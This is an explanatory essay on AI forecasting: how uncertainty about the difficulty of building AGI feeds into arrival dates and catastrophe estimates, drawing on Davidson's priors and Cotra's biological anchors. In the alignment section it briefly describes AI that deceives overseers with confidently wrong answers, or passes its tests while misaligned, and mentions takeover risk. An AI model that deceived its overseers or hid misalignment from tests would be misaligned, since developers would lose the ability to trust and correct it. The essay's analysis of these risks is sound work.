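# How uncertainty about the difficulty of building advanced AI affects forecasts of its arrival and of catastrophe

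## What a forecast of advanced AI has to assume about difficulty

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and governments try to estimate when it will arrive. Some also try to estimate how likely its arrival is to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Other forecasts concern transformative AI, whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of these milestones for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that surveys, prediction platforms and models built on computing trends had all shifted towards earlier dates over about five years. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers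 checked it.

Anyone who forecasts when advanced AI will arrive has to make an assumption, openly or not, about how hard it is to build. Nobody knows how hard it is, and much of the disagreement about dates comes from different guesses about that difficulty.

### Difficulty as a threshold

Capability difficulty is the amount of input (computation, research effort or time) needed to reach a stated level of AI. This amount is unknown, and a forecast estimates when rising input will reach it. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes one long-standing way to do this. Forecasters estimate how much computation AGI would take, using the human brain as a guide, and then date AGI to the year when developers will have that much.

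The arithmetic is short. Let D be the distance from today's input to the threshold, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and let g be the number of orders of magnitude by which the input grows each year. If g stays constant, the wait is

years to arrival = D / g

Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, or 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. A threshold a million times above today's level (D = 6) is then ten years away at the lower rate and a little under eight at the higher one. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the wait would be twenty years, though the problem would be no harder. If growth stays at fourfold a year but the forecaster thinks D could be anywhere from 2 to 12, the wait ranges from three years to twenty. Forecasters often measure the input as effective compute,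 which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, because better algorithms can do the same work with less computation.

The growth rate g need not stay constant. AI systems can help with AI research, and increases in the input then make it grow faster. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs rise gradually, but they deliberately assume no limit on how fast progress can go in calendar time.

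There is now some evidence of such a speed-up. The research group METR spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and credited most of the acceleration to AI itself. If the pace of progress doubled and stayed doubled, AI would reach the same thresholds in half as many years. But outsiders can check little of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores are also at best a proxy for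 distance to a threshold.

### Reading a timeline

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only one number from it, which may be the mode (the most likely year), the median (the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance) or the mean (the average date, weighted by probability).

The mean, median and mode coincide in a symmetrical distribution with a single peak. AI timelines are usually lopsided, with a long tail to the right, because the distribution cannot start before the present but has no fixed limit on the late side. If AGI has not arrived, it must require more inputs than developers have already put in. Growth in inputs may also slow before they reach the higher levels AGI might require, which would lengthen the tail.

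Suppose a forecaster in November 2026 puts the median wait for AGI at ten years, and the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely wait is then 3.7 years and the mean wait is 16.5 years. The forecaster could therefore give the arrival date as 2030, 2036 or 2043, depending on whether they report the most likely, median or mean wait. If they allow some chance that AGI never comes, there is no mean date, but there is still a median as long as that chance is below half.

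*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of superhuman AI, and many readers took its title for a prediction. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff in AI capabilities was 2028 at publication, and other team members' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

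The probability of very early arrival matters more for a forecast of catastrophe than for the median arrival date. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 and still disagree widely about the chance of arrival before 2030, when the world would have had the least time to prepare.

### Alignment difficulty and the risk of catastrophe

Alignment difficulty is the amount of work needed before an advanced AI system reliably does what its developers intend. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

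Capability difficulty delays the arrival of advanced AI, but alignment difficulty need not, because a company can train and release a system before anyone has finished making it safe. Misalignment can also be harder to notice than a lack of capability, since a misaligned model may pass its tests, while people can easily see when a model fails to write a working program. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens between the system's abilities and its overseers'. They add that safety methods with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time, so they favour measures that developers can apply quickly to present training methods.

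So a forecast of catastrophe needs both difficulties, and one identity joins them. Divide the time from now to the forecast's end date into periods that do not overlap. Then

P(catastrophe) = Σᵢ P(arrival in period i) × P(catastrophe | arrival in period i)

The second factor is the conditional risk. The identity follows from the law of total probability if "catastrophe" means one caused by advanced AI, because the risk is then zero if advanced AI does not arrive. Strictly, the conditional risk should also include only catastrophes before the end date.

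The difficulty of building advanced AI affects a forecast of catastrophe through the probability that AI arrives in each period. A forecaster who decides that AI is harder to build than she thought will move some probability q of arrival out of an early period, where the risk of catastrophe given arrival is r. If she moves it past the end of the forecast, the total probability of catastrophe falls by q × r. If she moves it to a later period within the forecast, where the conditional risk is s, the total changes by q × (s − r). For example, moving ten percentage points out of a period with a conditional risk of 30% lowers the total by three points if they go past the end date, and by one point if they go to a later period with a conditional risk of 20%.

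The three-point drop is partly an artefact of the forecast's end date. The delay moves some of the risk past that date without reducing it, so a later end date would bring it back into the forecast. For a forecast with no end date, a temporary delay matters only if it changes the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI is built.

It is unclear whether a later arrival would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once advanced AI exists, or leave it unchanged. More years help if alignment researchers can use them. But if AI is hard to build because today's methods are not enough, the eventual system would come from methods nobody has invented yet, and safety work tailored to present methods might carry over badly. The risk also depends on how developers behave. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an alignment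 researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes that they will do better. Because his figure depends on behavior rather than a date, a forecaster who wanted to use it to calculate the risk of catastrophe over time would have to add a guess about how developers will behave in each period. Many of the single figures called "P(doom)" leave out both the condition and the time span, which makes them hard to compare.

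### Three meanings of a long timeline

Someone who says AGI is thirty years off may mean that the problem is harder than others think. On this view, D in the notation above is large because present methods lack something important that will take a great deal of work to find.

Advanced AI may also arrive late because inputs grow slowly, even if the problem is no harder than other forecasters suppose. Investors might pull back, chips might run short, or governments might intervene. A deliberate pause is the clearest example, since it adds years to the wait without changing the inputs required. Forecasts of early arrival often assume there will be no such pause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, gives dates conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

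A long timeline can also come from a demanding definition of the goal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap reflects the wait for economic deployment, and part seems to come from how the questions were worded. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the first system will have a given ability, while economists tend to forecast when its effects will show up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

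Forecasters can revise difficulty and speed separately. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an AI that would replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the difficulty by cutting the length of task such a system must manage from three years to one. He had also raised his estimate of the speed of progress, assuming that the length of task AI can manage doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

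The risk of catastrophe depends partly on why AGI is expected later. If inputs grow more slowly, alignment researchers get extra years before much the same system arrives. If the problem is harder, they also get extra years, but the system that arrives may be different. A stricter definition of AGI moves the forecast date but gives them no extra time, because the same systems are still built on the same schedule. Systems that fall short of AGI on any definition could still be dangerous, for instance in cyberattacks or biological research, so a forecaster who counts risk only from the date of full automation will miss any earlier harm.

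All of this bears on how to read the current spread:

- Lifland and colleagues think it likely that 2027 will bring an AI researcher so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities in about 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).
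- Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, which Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, connects with its strict definition: AI must outdo the top tenth of professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

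The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report appeared, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 partly reflects different goals and different evidence. It also reflects disagreement, and Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The blogger Zvi welcomed the latest shortening of timelines, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The recent record does count against the slower forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that most groups had expected too little, with superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) among the worst. It is less clear how far this should move anyone's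 date for AGI, because predicting the rate of progress correctly does not show how much progress AGI requires.

### How forecasters estimate the threshold

Nobody can observe the threshold directly, so each family of methods uses a substitute. Some forecasters work from priors, the probabilities they hold before looking at detailed evidence. They ask how long comparable research goals have taken, or spread their belief over many orders of magnitude of effort and rule out the levels that people have already tried without success. Others build compute models, which express the threshold as an amount of computation, often by comparison with the brain, and project when developers will be able to afford it. Sarma and colleagues warn that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to them can move the forecast date by decades.

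Trend extrapolation extends a measurable trend, such as benchmark scores or the length of task a model can complete, to a level chosen to represent the goal. The choice of level is the assumption about difficulty. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know which task length would correspond to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite length would. Surveys and forecasting panels ask people directly for dates and probabilities, so each respondent's view of the difficulty goes unstated. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

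## Priors for a problem of unknown difficulty

A forecaster who cannot reliably measure progress towards AGI still knows roughly how much work people have put into it, and that the work has not yet succeeded. To forecast AGI's arrival date from those two facts, she needs a prior over how hard the problem is.

### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple prior of this kind in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It was meant for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture, creating a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but planners could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can estimate the cost of solving the other problems, even to within a factor of ten.

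In his model, each problem has a threshold D. Spending less than D resources achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. (D here is the total resources needed. In the previous section it was the distance still to go, in orders of magnitude.) The model is meant for people so unsure of D that they would not put more than about a 30% chance on its falling in any range from X to 10X, which means their belief must cover more than three orders of magnitude.

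Someone that uncertain has little reason to favour one part of the range over the part next to it. Cotton-Barratt therefore approximates her belief with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten within a range the same probability. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success before total spending reaches z is

P(success before z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose D lies between one and a million units of effort, a range of about twenty doublings, and is equally likely to fall in any of them. Each doubling then has about a 5% chance of containing D. Going from one unit to two is as likely to solve the problem as going from 400,000 to 800,000, so a single extra unit adds less to the chance of success as the total grows.

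If people spend 1,000 units and fail, they have ruled out the lower half of the logarithmic range. The remaining probability spreads over three orders of magnitude instead of six, so the next doubling has a 10% chance of success. That chance is higher than before, even though the problem has turned out harder than it might have been, because the forecaster still believes that a million units would be enough and spending is now closer to that limit.

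A forecaster may have no idea where the upper limit lies. For that case Cotton-Barratt describes a prior that Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for general-purpose AI. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold a prior that looks the same at every scale, which means a power law. After z units of failed effort, her belief about the total required is a Pareto distribution, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is

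α / z

The number α sets how thick the tail is, and a low α means the problem may well be extremely hard. Under this prior, the next doubling of total effort always has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of success, however much effort has already failed. That chance is 50% if α is 1 and about 7% if α is 0.1.

The right value of α is hard to determine, and Cotton-Barratt thought people would find it easier to estimate an upper limit. When a reader asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, he said he had not really been defending the choice of that distribution and referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen.

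The width of the range matters as much as its position. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a later essay that uses the log-uniform model, shows that the chance of success from a given increase in effort is inversely proportional to the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. If inputs grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, each year inside the range accounts for 10% of the original probability when the range spans six orders of magnitude, and 5% when it spans twelve. So a forecaster who becomes less sure how hard AGI is should usually spread the probability of its arrival over more years.

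The log-uniform approximation works badly when people know something definite about the difficulty. If part of a job is routine and will certainly take 1,000 units, the whole job can't take fewer. If a slow method is certain to succeed with 100,000 units, a lot of probability is concentrated at that figure. People compare AI with the brain to try to find such limits.

### Counting failed years

In 2021, Tom Davidson used similar reasoning in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He then imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. He asked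 what that person should believe in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

Davidson starts by treating each year as a trial that succeeds with the same unknown probability. The classic way to estimate such a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, then takes successes as a share of the total. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

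65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial. In 1956, the rule would have given a 91% probability of AGI within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised that to 99%, although nothing about the problem had changed.

His remedy is to change the imaginary record. He begins with one "virtual success" and 299 virtual failures, so the first-trial probability is 1/300. This expresses how easy AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. The 64 real failures lower the yearly chance to 1/364, and the chance of sixteen more failures is 363/379. That leaves about 4% for AGI by 2036. More generally, with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is

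m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson keeps the forecast from depending on the unit of time by choosing a first-trial probability that gives a sensible chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first twenty years. Switching from years to months would then lower the probability for each trial but barely change the forecast.

The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds her initial estimate. Half a virtual success and 149.5 virtual failures also give a first-trial probability of 1/300, but the real failures then count for more, and the chance by 2036 falls to 3.6%. With ten virtual successes and the same first-trial probability, the chance rises to 5.1%. Starting the count in 2000, around when computers as powerful as the brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. These choices all matter much less than the first-trial probability.

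The long record of failure also lowers the forecast only slightly. Davidson's formula gives 4.2% for a sixteen-year period, and it would have given 5.1% if he had ignored all 64 failed years. He concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, without other evidence, must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

After very many failures, the first-trial probability has almost no effect, and the chance of success per trial is close to the number of virtual successes divided by the number of failures. This is the Pareto formula with the number of virtual successes in place of α.

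### Counting research and computation

AI research involved far more people and computing power in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run to date. He counts percentage increases because he does not know how many orders of magnitude AGI will take, which is much the same reason that Cotton-Barratt counts doublings.

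For the researcher-year version, he assumes that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research is growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half trials. The 64 failed years become about 159 failed trials, the 16 years to 2036 contain about 40 more trials, and the formula gives a probability of 8%.

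For the version based on computation, Davidson needs a way to convert between research and computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, and Davidson estimates that total research effort roughly doubled in that time. He infers that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He also considers estimates based on the brain and on evolution, some of them with a later start date, and settles on 15% for this version.

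His final forecast combines the three kinds of trial, giving each 30% of the initial weight and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With less favourable inputs, including a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the chance by 2036 falls to 1%. It rises to 18% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, more weight on research and computation, and a start date that is probably 2000.

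### The possibility that AGI is impossible

Laplace's rule and the Pareto prior both assign zero probability to the problem being impossible to solve. When a reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked, he agreed that his model assumed the task was possible, and suggested multiplying its results by the probability that this assumption is true.

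That probability should itself change as failures accumulate. If AGI is impossible, every year is bound to fail, so each failed year is some evidence for impossibility. Davidson calculated the effect of starting with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, using calendar years from 1956 and one virtual success:

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, with that weight | AGI by 2036, if certainly possible |
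|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the adjustment is small. Someone who began at 1/10 would have been very surprised by 64 years of failure, and would now think AGI was probably impossible. She would therefore give AGI by 2036 a lower probability than someone who began at 1/50. Davidson thinks it implausible that the failures so far are such strong evidence that AGI is impossible, and takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

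### Choosing the comparison

The forecast depends largely on the first-trial probability, so critics can fairly ask where 1/300 comes from. Davidson drew on four reference classes, groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some way.

He thought the most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. To allow for the list's bias towards problems that people could solve, he took 1/300 as a cautious estimate of the yearly chance of success and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He also compared AGI with inventions that transformed work and society. If there have been only two of those, the yearly chance of another should be low, and he put the upper limit for AGI at about 1/130.

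He also checked whether his method would predict too many breakthroughs elsewhere. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and he expects fewer than one to succeed every two decades, the first-trial probability for each should be under 1/100. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, each of which has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI.

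People who chose different reference classes could get very different answers. Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon, of which people have achieved only the last. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's report, warns that this choice makes a very big difference to the conclusions.

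Davidson accepts most of this. He calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak, and says a reasonable person could differ from him by at least a factor of three in either direction. That alone could put the calendar-year forecast between 1.6% and 8.9%. He also thinks it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3000. He argues that the assumption is at least visible, and he provides a calculator so that readers can replace it with their own. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives little reason to prefer 8% to 3% or 15%.

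### Research as a series of trials

Davidson's model also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. This is untrue of research, because discoveries build on one another. For example, nobody could have built AGI in 1957.

He replies that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a distribution over the total effort required, and that his choice of inputs matters more than the distribution's shape. To test this, he built a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and set it to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as his simpler model. The yearly chance began much lower, but after about fifty years it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. In another version, researchers must solve several independent problems in any order. With a hundred such problems, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%, because less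 probability falls in the early decades.

The agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. In Davidson's sequential model she has no information about this, so for all she can tell there may be only one. If she knew that several hard steps remained, her forecast for the near future would be much lower. Davidson says that his argument is not conclusive and that he tried only a few models of this type.

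In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) studies a solver who does not know whether her approach can work or whether the problem is easy or hard. When she fails, her approach may be bad, or it may be good but need more time.

Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, a researcher's approach has an even chance of being sound, and a sound approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem. Let one unit of effort be the average amount a sound approach needs on a hard problem. After one unit of effort without success, Wu's formula gives a 55% probability that the problem is hard. After five units, the probability is back to almost exactly 50%, because by then she is nearly certain that her approach is flawed, and the failure of a flawed approach is no evidence of how hard the problem is.

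A researcher who knew how hard the problem was would give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. If she doesn't know, the failure of a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and therefore that the first approach was sound but slow. Wu shows that her best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

Wu's paper mentions AGI only as a passing example and offers no dates, but its argument affects how to count the years since 1956. If researchers spent most of the early decades on methods that could never have produced AGI, those years are weak evidence of how hard it is to build with the right methods. That would support Davidson's later start date. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 hardly matters if the first-trial probability is 1/300, but at 1/50 it raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%.

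### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems of the time were obviously far less capable than people. He said he was offering a prior, which forecasters should then adjust for whatever else they knew.

By late 2026, the omission has the opposite effect. Someone who still considered only how many years had passed without AGI would have counted 69 by the end of 2025, with eleven left until the end of 2036. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, her estimated probability of AGI by 2036 would have fallen from 4.2% to 2.9%. Over the same period, most other forecasts moved towards earlier dates.

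Faster progress alone cannot close the gap between this prior and Metaculus's forecast. If every year from 2026 counted as 1.9 trials, in line with METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.4%. Each year would have to count as about 33 trials for the chance to reach 50%. Metaculus users, whose median is about 2033, must therefore believe that AGI is much closer than this prior implies, or much easier to build. Part of the difference comes from Metaculus's looser criteria for AGI.

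Davidson's assumptions about computation are also out of date. The largest training run he knew of, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. His cautious case allowed for a $100 million run by 2036 and a hundredfold fall in the price of computation, which together give 2,200 times the computation used for GPT-3. At the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues estimate, developers would have reached that level by early 2026, and would reach the level in his $100 billion case between late 2028 and 2031. Using only the $100 billion case raises his computation forecast from 15% to 20%, before accounting for the failed trials since 2020.

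To move from Davidson's 8% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about what AI systems can do. That evidence must be about 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. AI that measurably speeds up AI research could plausibly be that strong a sign, since it is much easier to imagine ten years before AGI than a hundred years before it. Davidson's distribution, which according to Epoch AI does not reach 50% until after 2100, is therefore a poor guide for anyone who accepts that evidence. It remains relevant to a forecaster who thinks that today's systems could keep improving for a long time and still lack something essential, because she cannot use their progress to measure how much work is left.

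## Biological anchors, which measure difficulty in computation

Davidson's prior leaves out how close AI has come to AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same funder, had already tried to estimate the remaining distance. In September 2020 she released a long report through a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when a developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model that would count as transformative AI if run in many copies. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", but the report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

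Ajeya Cotra measures the difficulty of building advanced AI by estimating how much computation training it would require with 2020 algorithms. Her estimate spans many orders of magnitude.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it had taken to produce a brain. She used six possible answers, which she called biological anchors.

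Most of the anchors start from the brain's computing speed. Joe Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated it at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A middle value of 10¹⁵ follows if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each synapse passes about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one operation. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 walk-through of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra then assumed that an AI of equal ability would need ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain. She based this on comparisons of engineered devices with natural ones and of existing AI with animals.

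Under the lifetime anchor, training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3's training had come within a factor of ten of this figure, which made the figure look much too low. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), Cotra raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP and still gave the anchor little weight.

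Three anchors are based on a hypothetical neural network that runs about as fast as the brain and has as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as networks of that speed usually have. Cotra estimated that training it would take about H × 10³⁰ FLOP, based on how smaller networks had improved with more data. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may have to wait ten years. Cotra did not know what H would be for a transformative model, so she used three ranges: short (one second to about 17 minutes), medium (about 17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to about 32 years).

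The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. It is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and that AI researchers might do something similar. Testing each genome takes a lifetime, so this anchor assumes a long horizon.

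The evolution anchor supposes that developers must match all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Alexander gives the total as 10⁴¹ FLOP, the product of 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which is about how fast a nematode worm's nervous system computes.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
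|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These are Epoch AI's figures. Its summary gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, while Alexander's summary reverses these weights. Alexander also gives lower requirements for the three neural-network anchors because he uses the bottom of each range. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

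### From a requirement to a date

Three trends determine when a developer can meet the requirement. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to double every two years afterward until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

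Under the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves it every two and a half years, it would fall to 7.5 × 10³³ by 2025. In that year $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving a gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude. Together, the three trends multiply what a developer can afford by about 2.5 a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude, so the gap would close in about 19 years, around 2044.

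Cotra's model, with all six anchors, a wide spread around each and the reserved 10%, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Dividing orders of magnitude by yearly growth, as in the first section, also converts a disagreement about difficulty into years. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. A goal that is ten times harder then takes only ten months longer to reach. If effective compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, or 0.18 orders of magnitude, the harder goal takes 5.7 years longer. At the growth Cotra expected after 2025, it takes 2.6 years longer.

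### The long right tail

A slowdown in compute growth can greatly stretch a forecast's right tail. For example, a forecaster might think AGI needs up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute and consider every value in that range equally likely. She expects effective compute to grow fifteenfold a year for five years and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. The first five years cover 5.9 orders of magnitude, so they hold 59% of her probability, about 12% a year. The other 41% is spread over the next 23 years, at less than 2% a year.

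In Cotra's model, spending reaches 1% of the American economy in the early 2040s and can then grow only as fast as the economy, which she assumed grows 3% a year. From then on, making the goal ten times harder delays it by 3.9 years instead of 2.6. Once the price of computation also stops falling, the delay is about 7.5 years. If algorithms stopped improving too, only economic growth would remain, and the delay would be 78 years.

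The supply of chips and power also limits how fast compute can grow, because factories and power stations take years to build and a developer cannot make up for a shortage just by offering more money. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that compute growth will probably start to slow about four years later, around 2029.

A shortage of computation would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need computation to run the experiments that test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models computation for training and for experiments separately. In its model, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computation. Task length and computation both rose exponentially at OpenAI between 2018 and 2025. This is consistent with the model, but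 seven years of rising together is weak evidence that one drives the other.

If the link between computation and algorithmic progress is real, a slowdown would be severe. Suppose growth in training computation fell from fivefold a year to about 1.3-fold, the rate allowed by the fall in computing prices that Cotra projects. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, growth in effective compute would drop from fifteenfold a year to about 1.6-fold. A forecaster who expects such a slowdown by 2030 should therefore expect AGI either fairly soon or perhaps not for decades.

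### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years after the draft, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. By the identity in the first section, a forecaster who made that change and held the conditional risk at 20% would add four percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2036.

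Her main reason was that she no longer thought the model had to be able to do almost everything a remote worker can. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because AI developers working ten times faster could do the remaining ten years of work in one. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them.

Cotra also came to expect that a transformative model would take less training. She had thought it would need long horizons mainly so that it could learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Models that write code seemed able to speed up research without that ability, so she gave more weight to the possibility that enlarging language models, whose horizon is about one second, would be enough.

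She also found that she had underestimated by nearly tenfold how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the 2.5-fold annual growth she expected after 2025, that error equaled only about two and a half years of growth.

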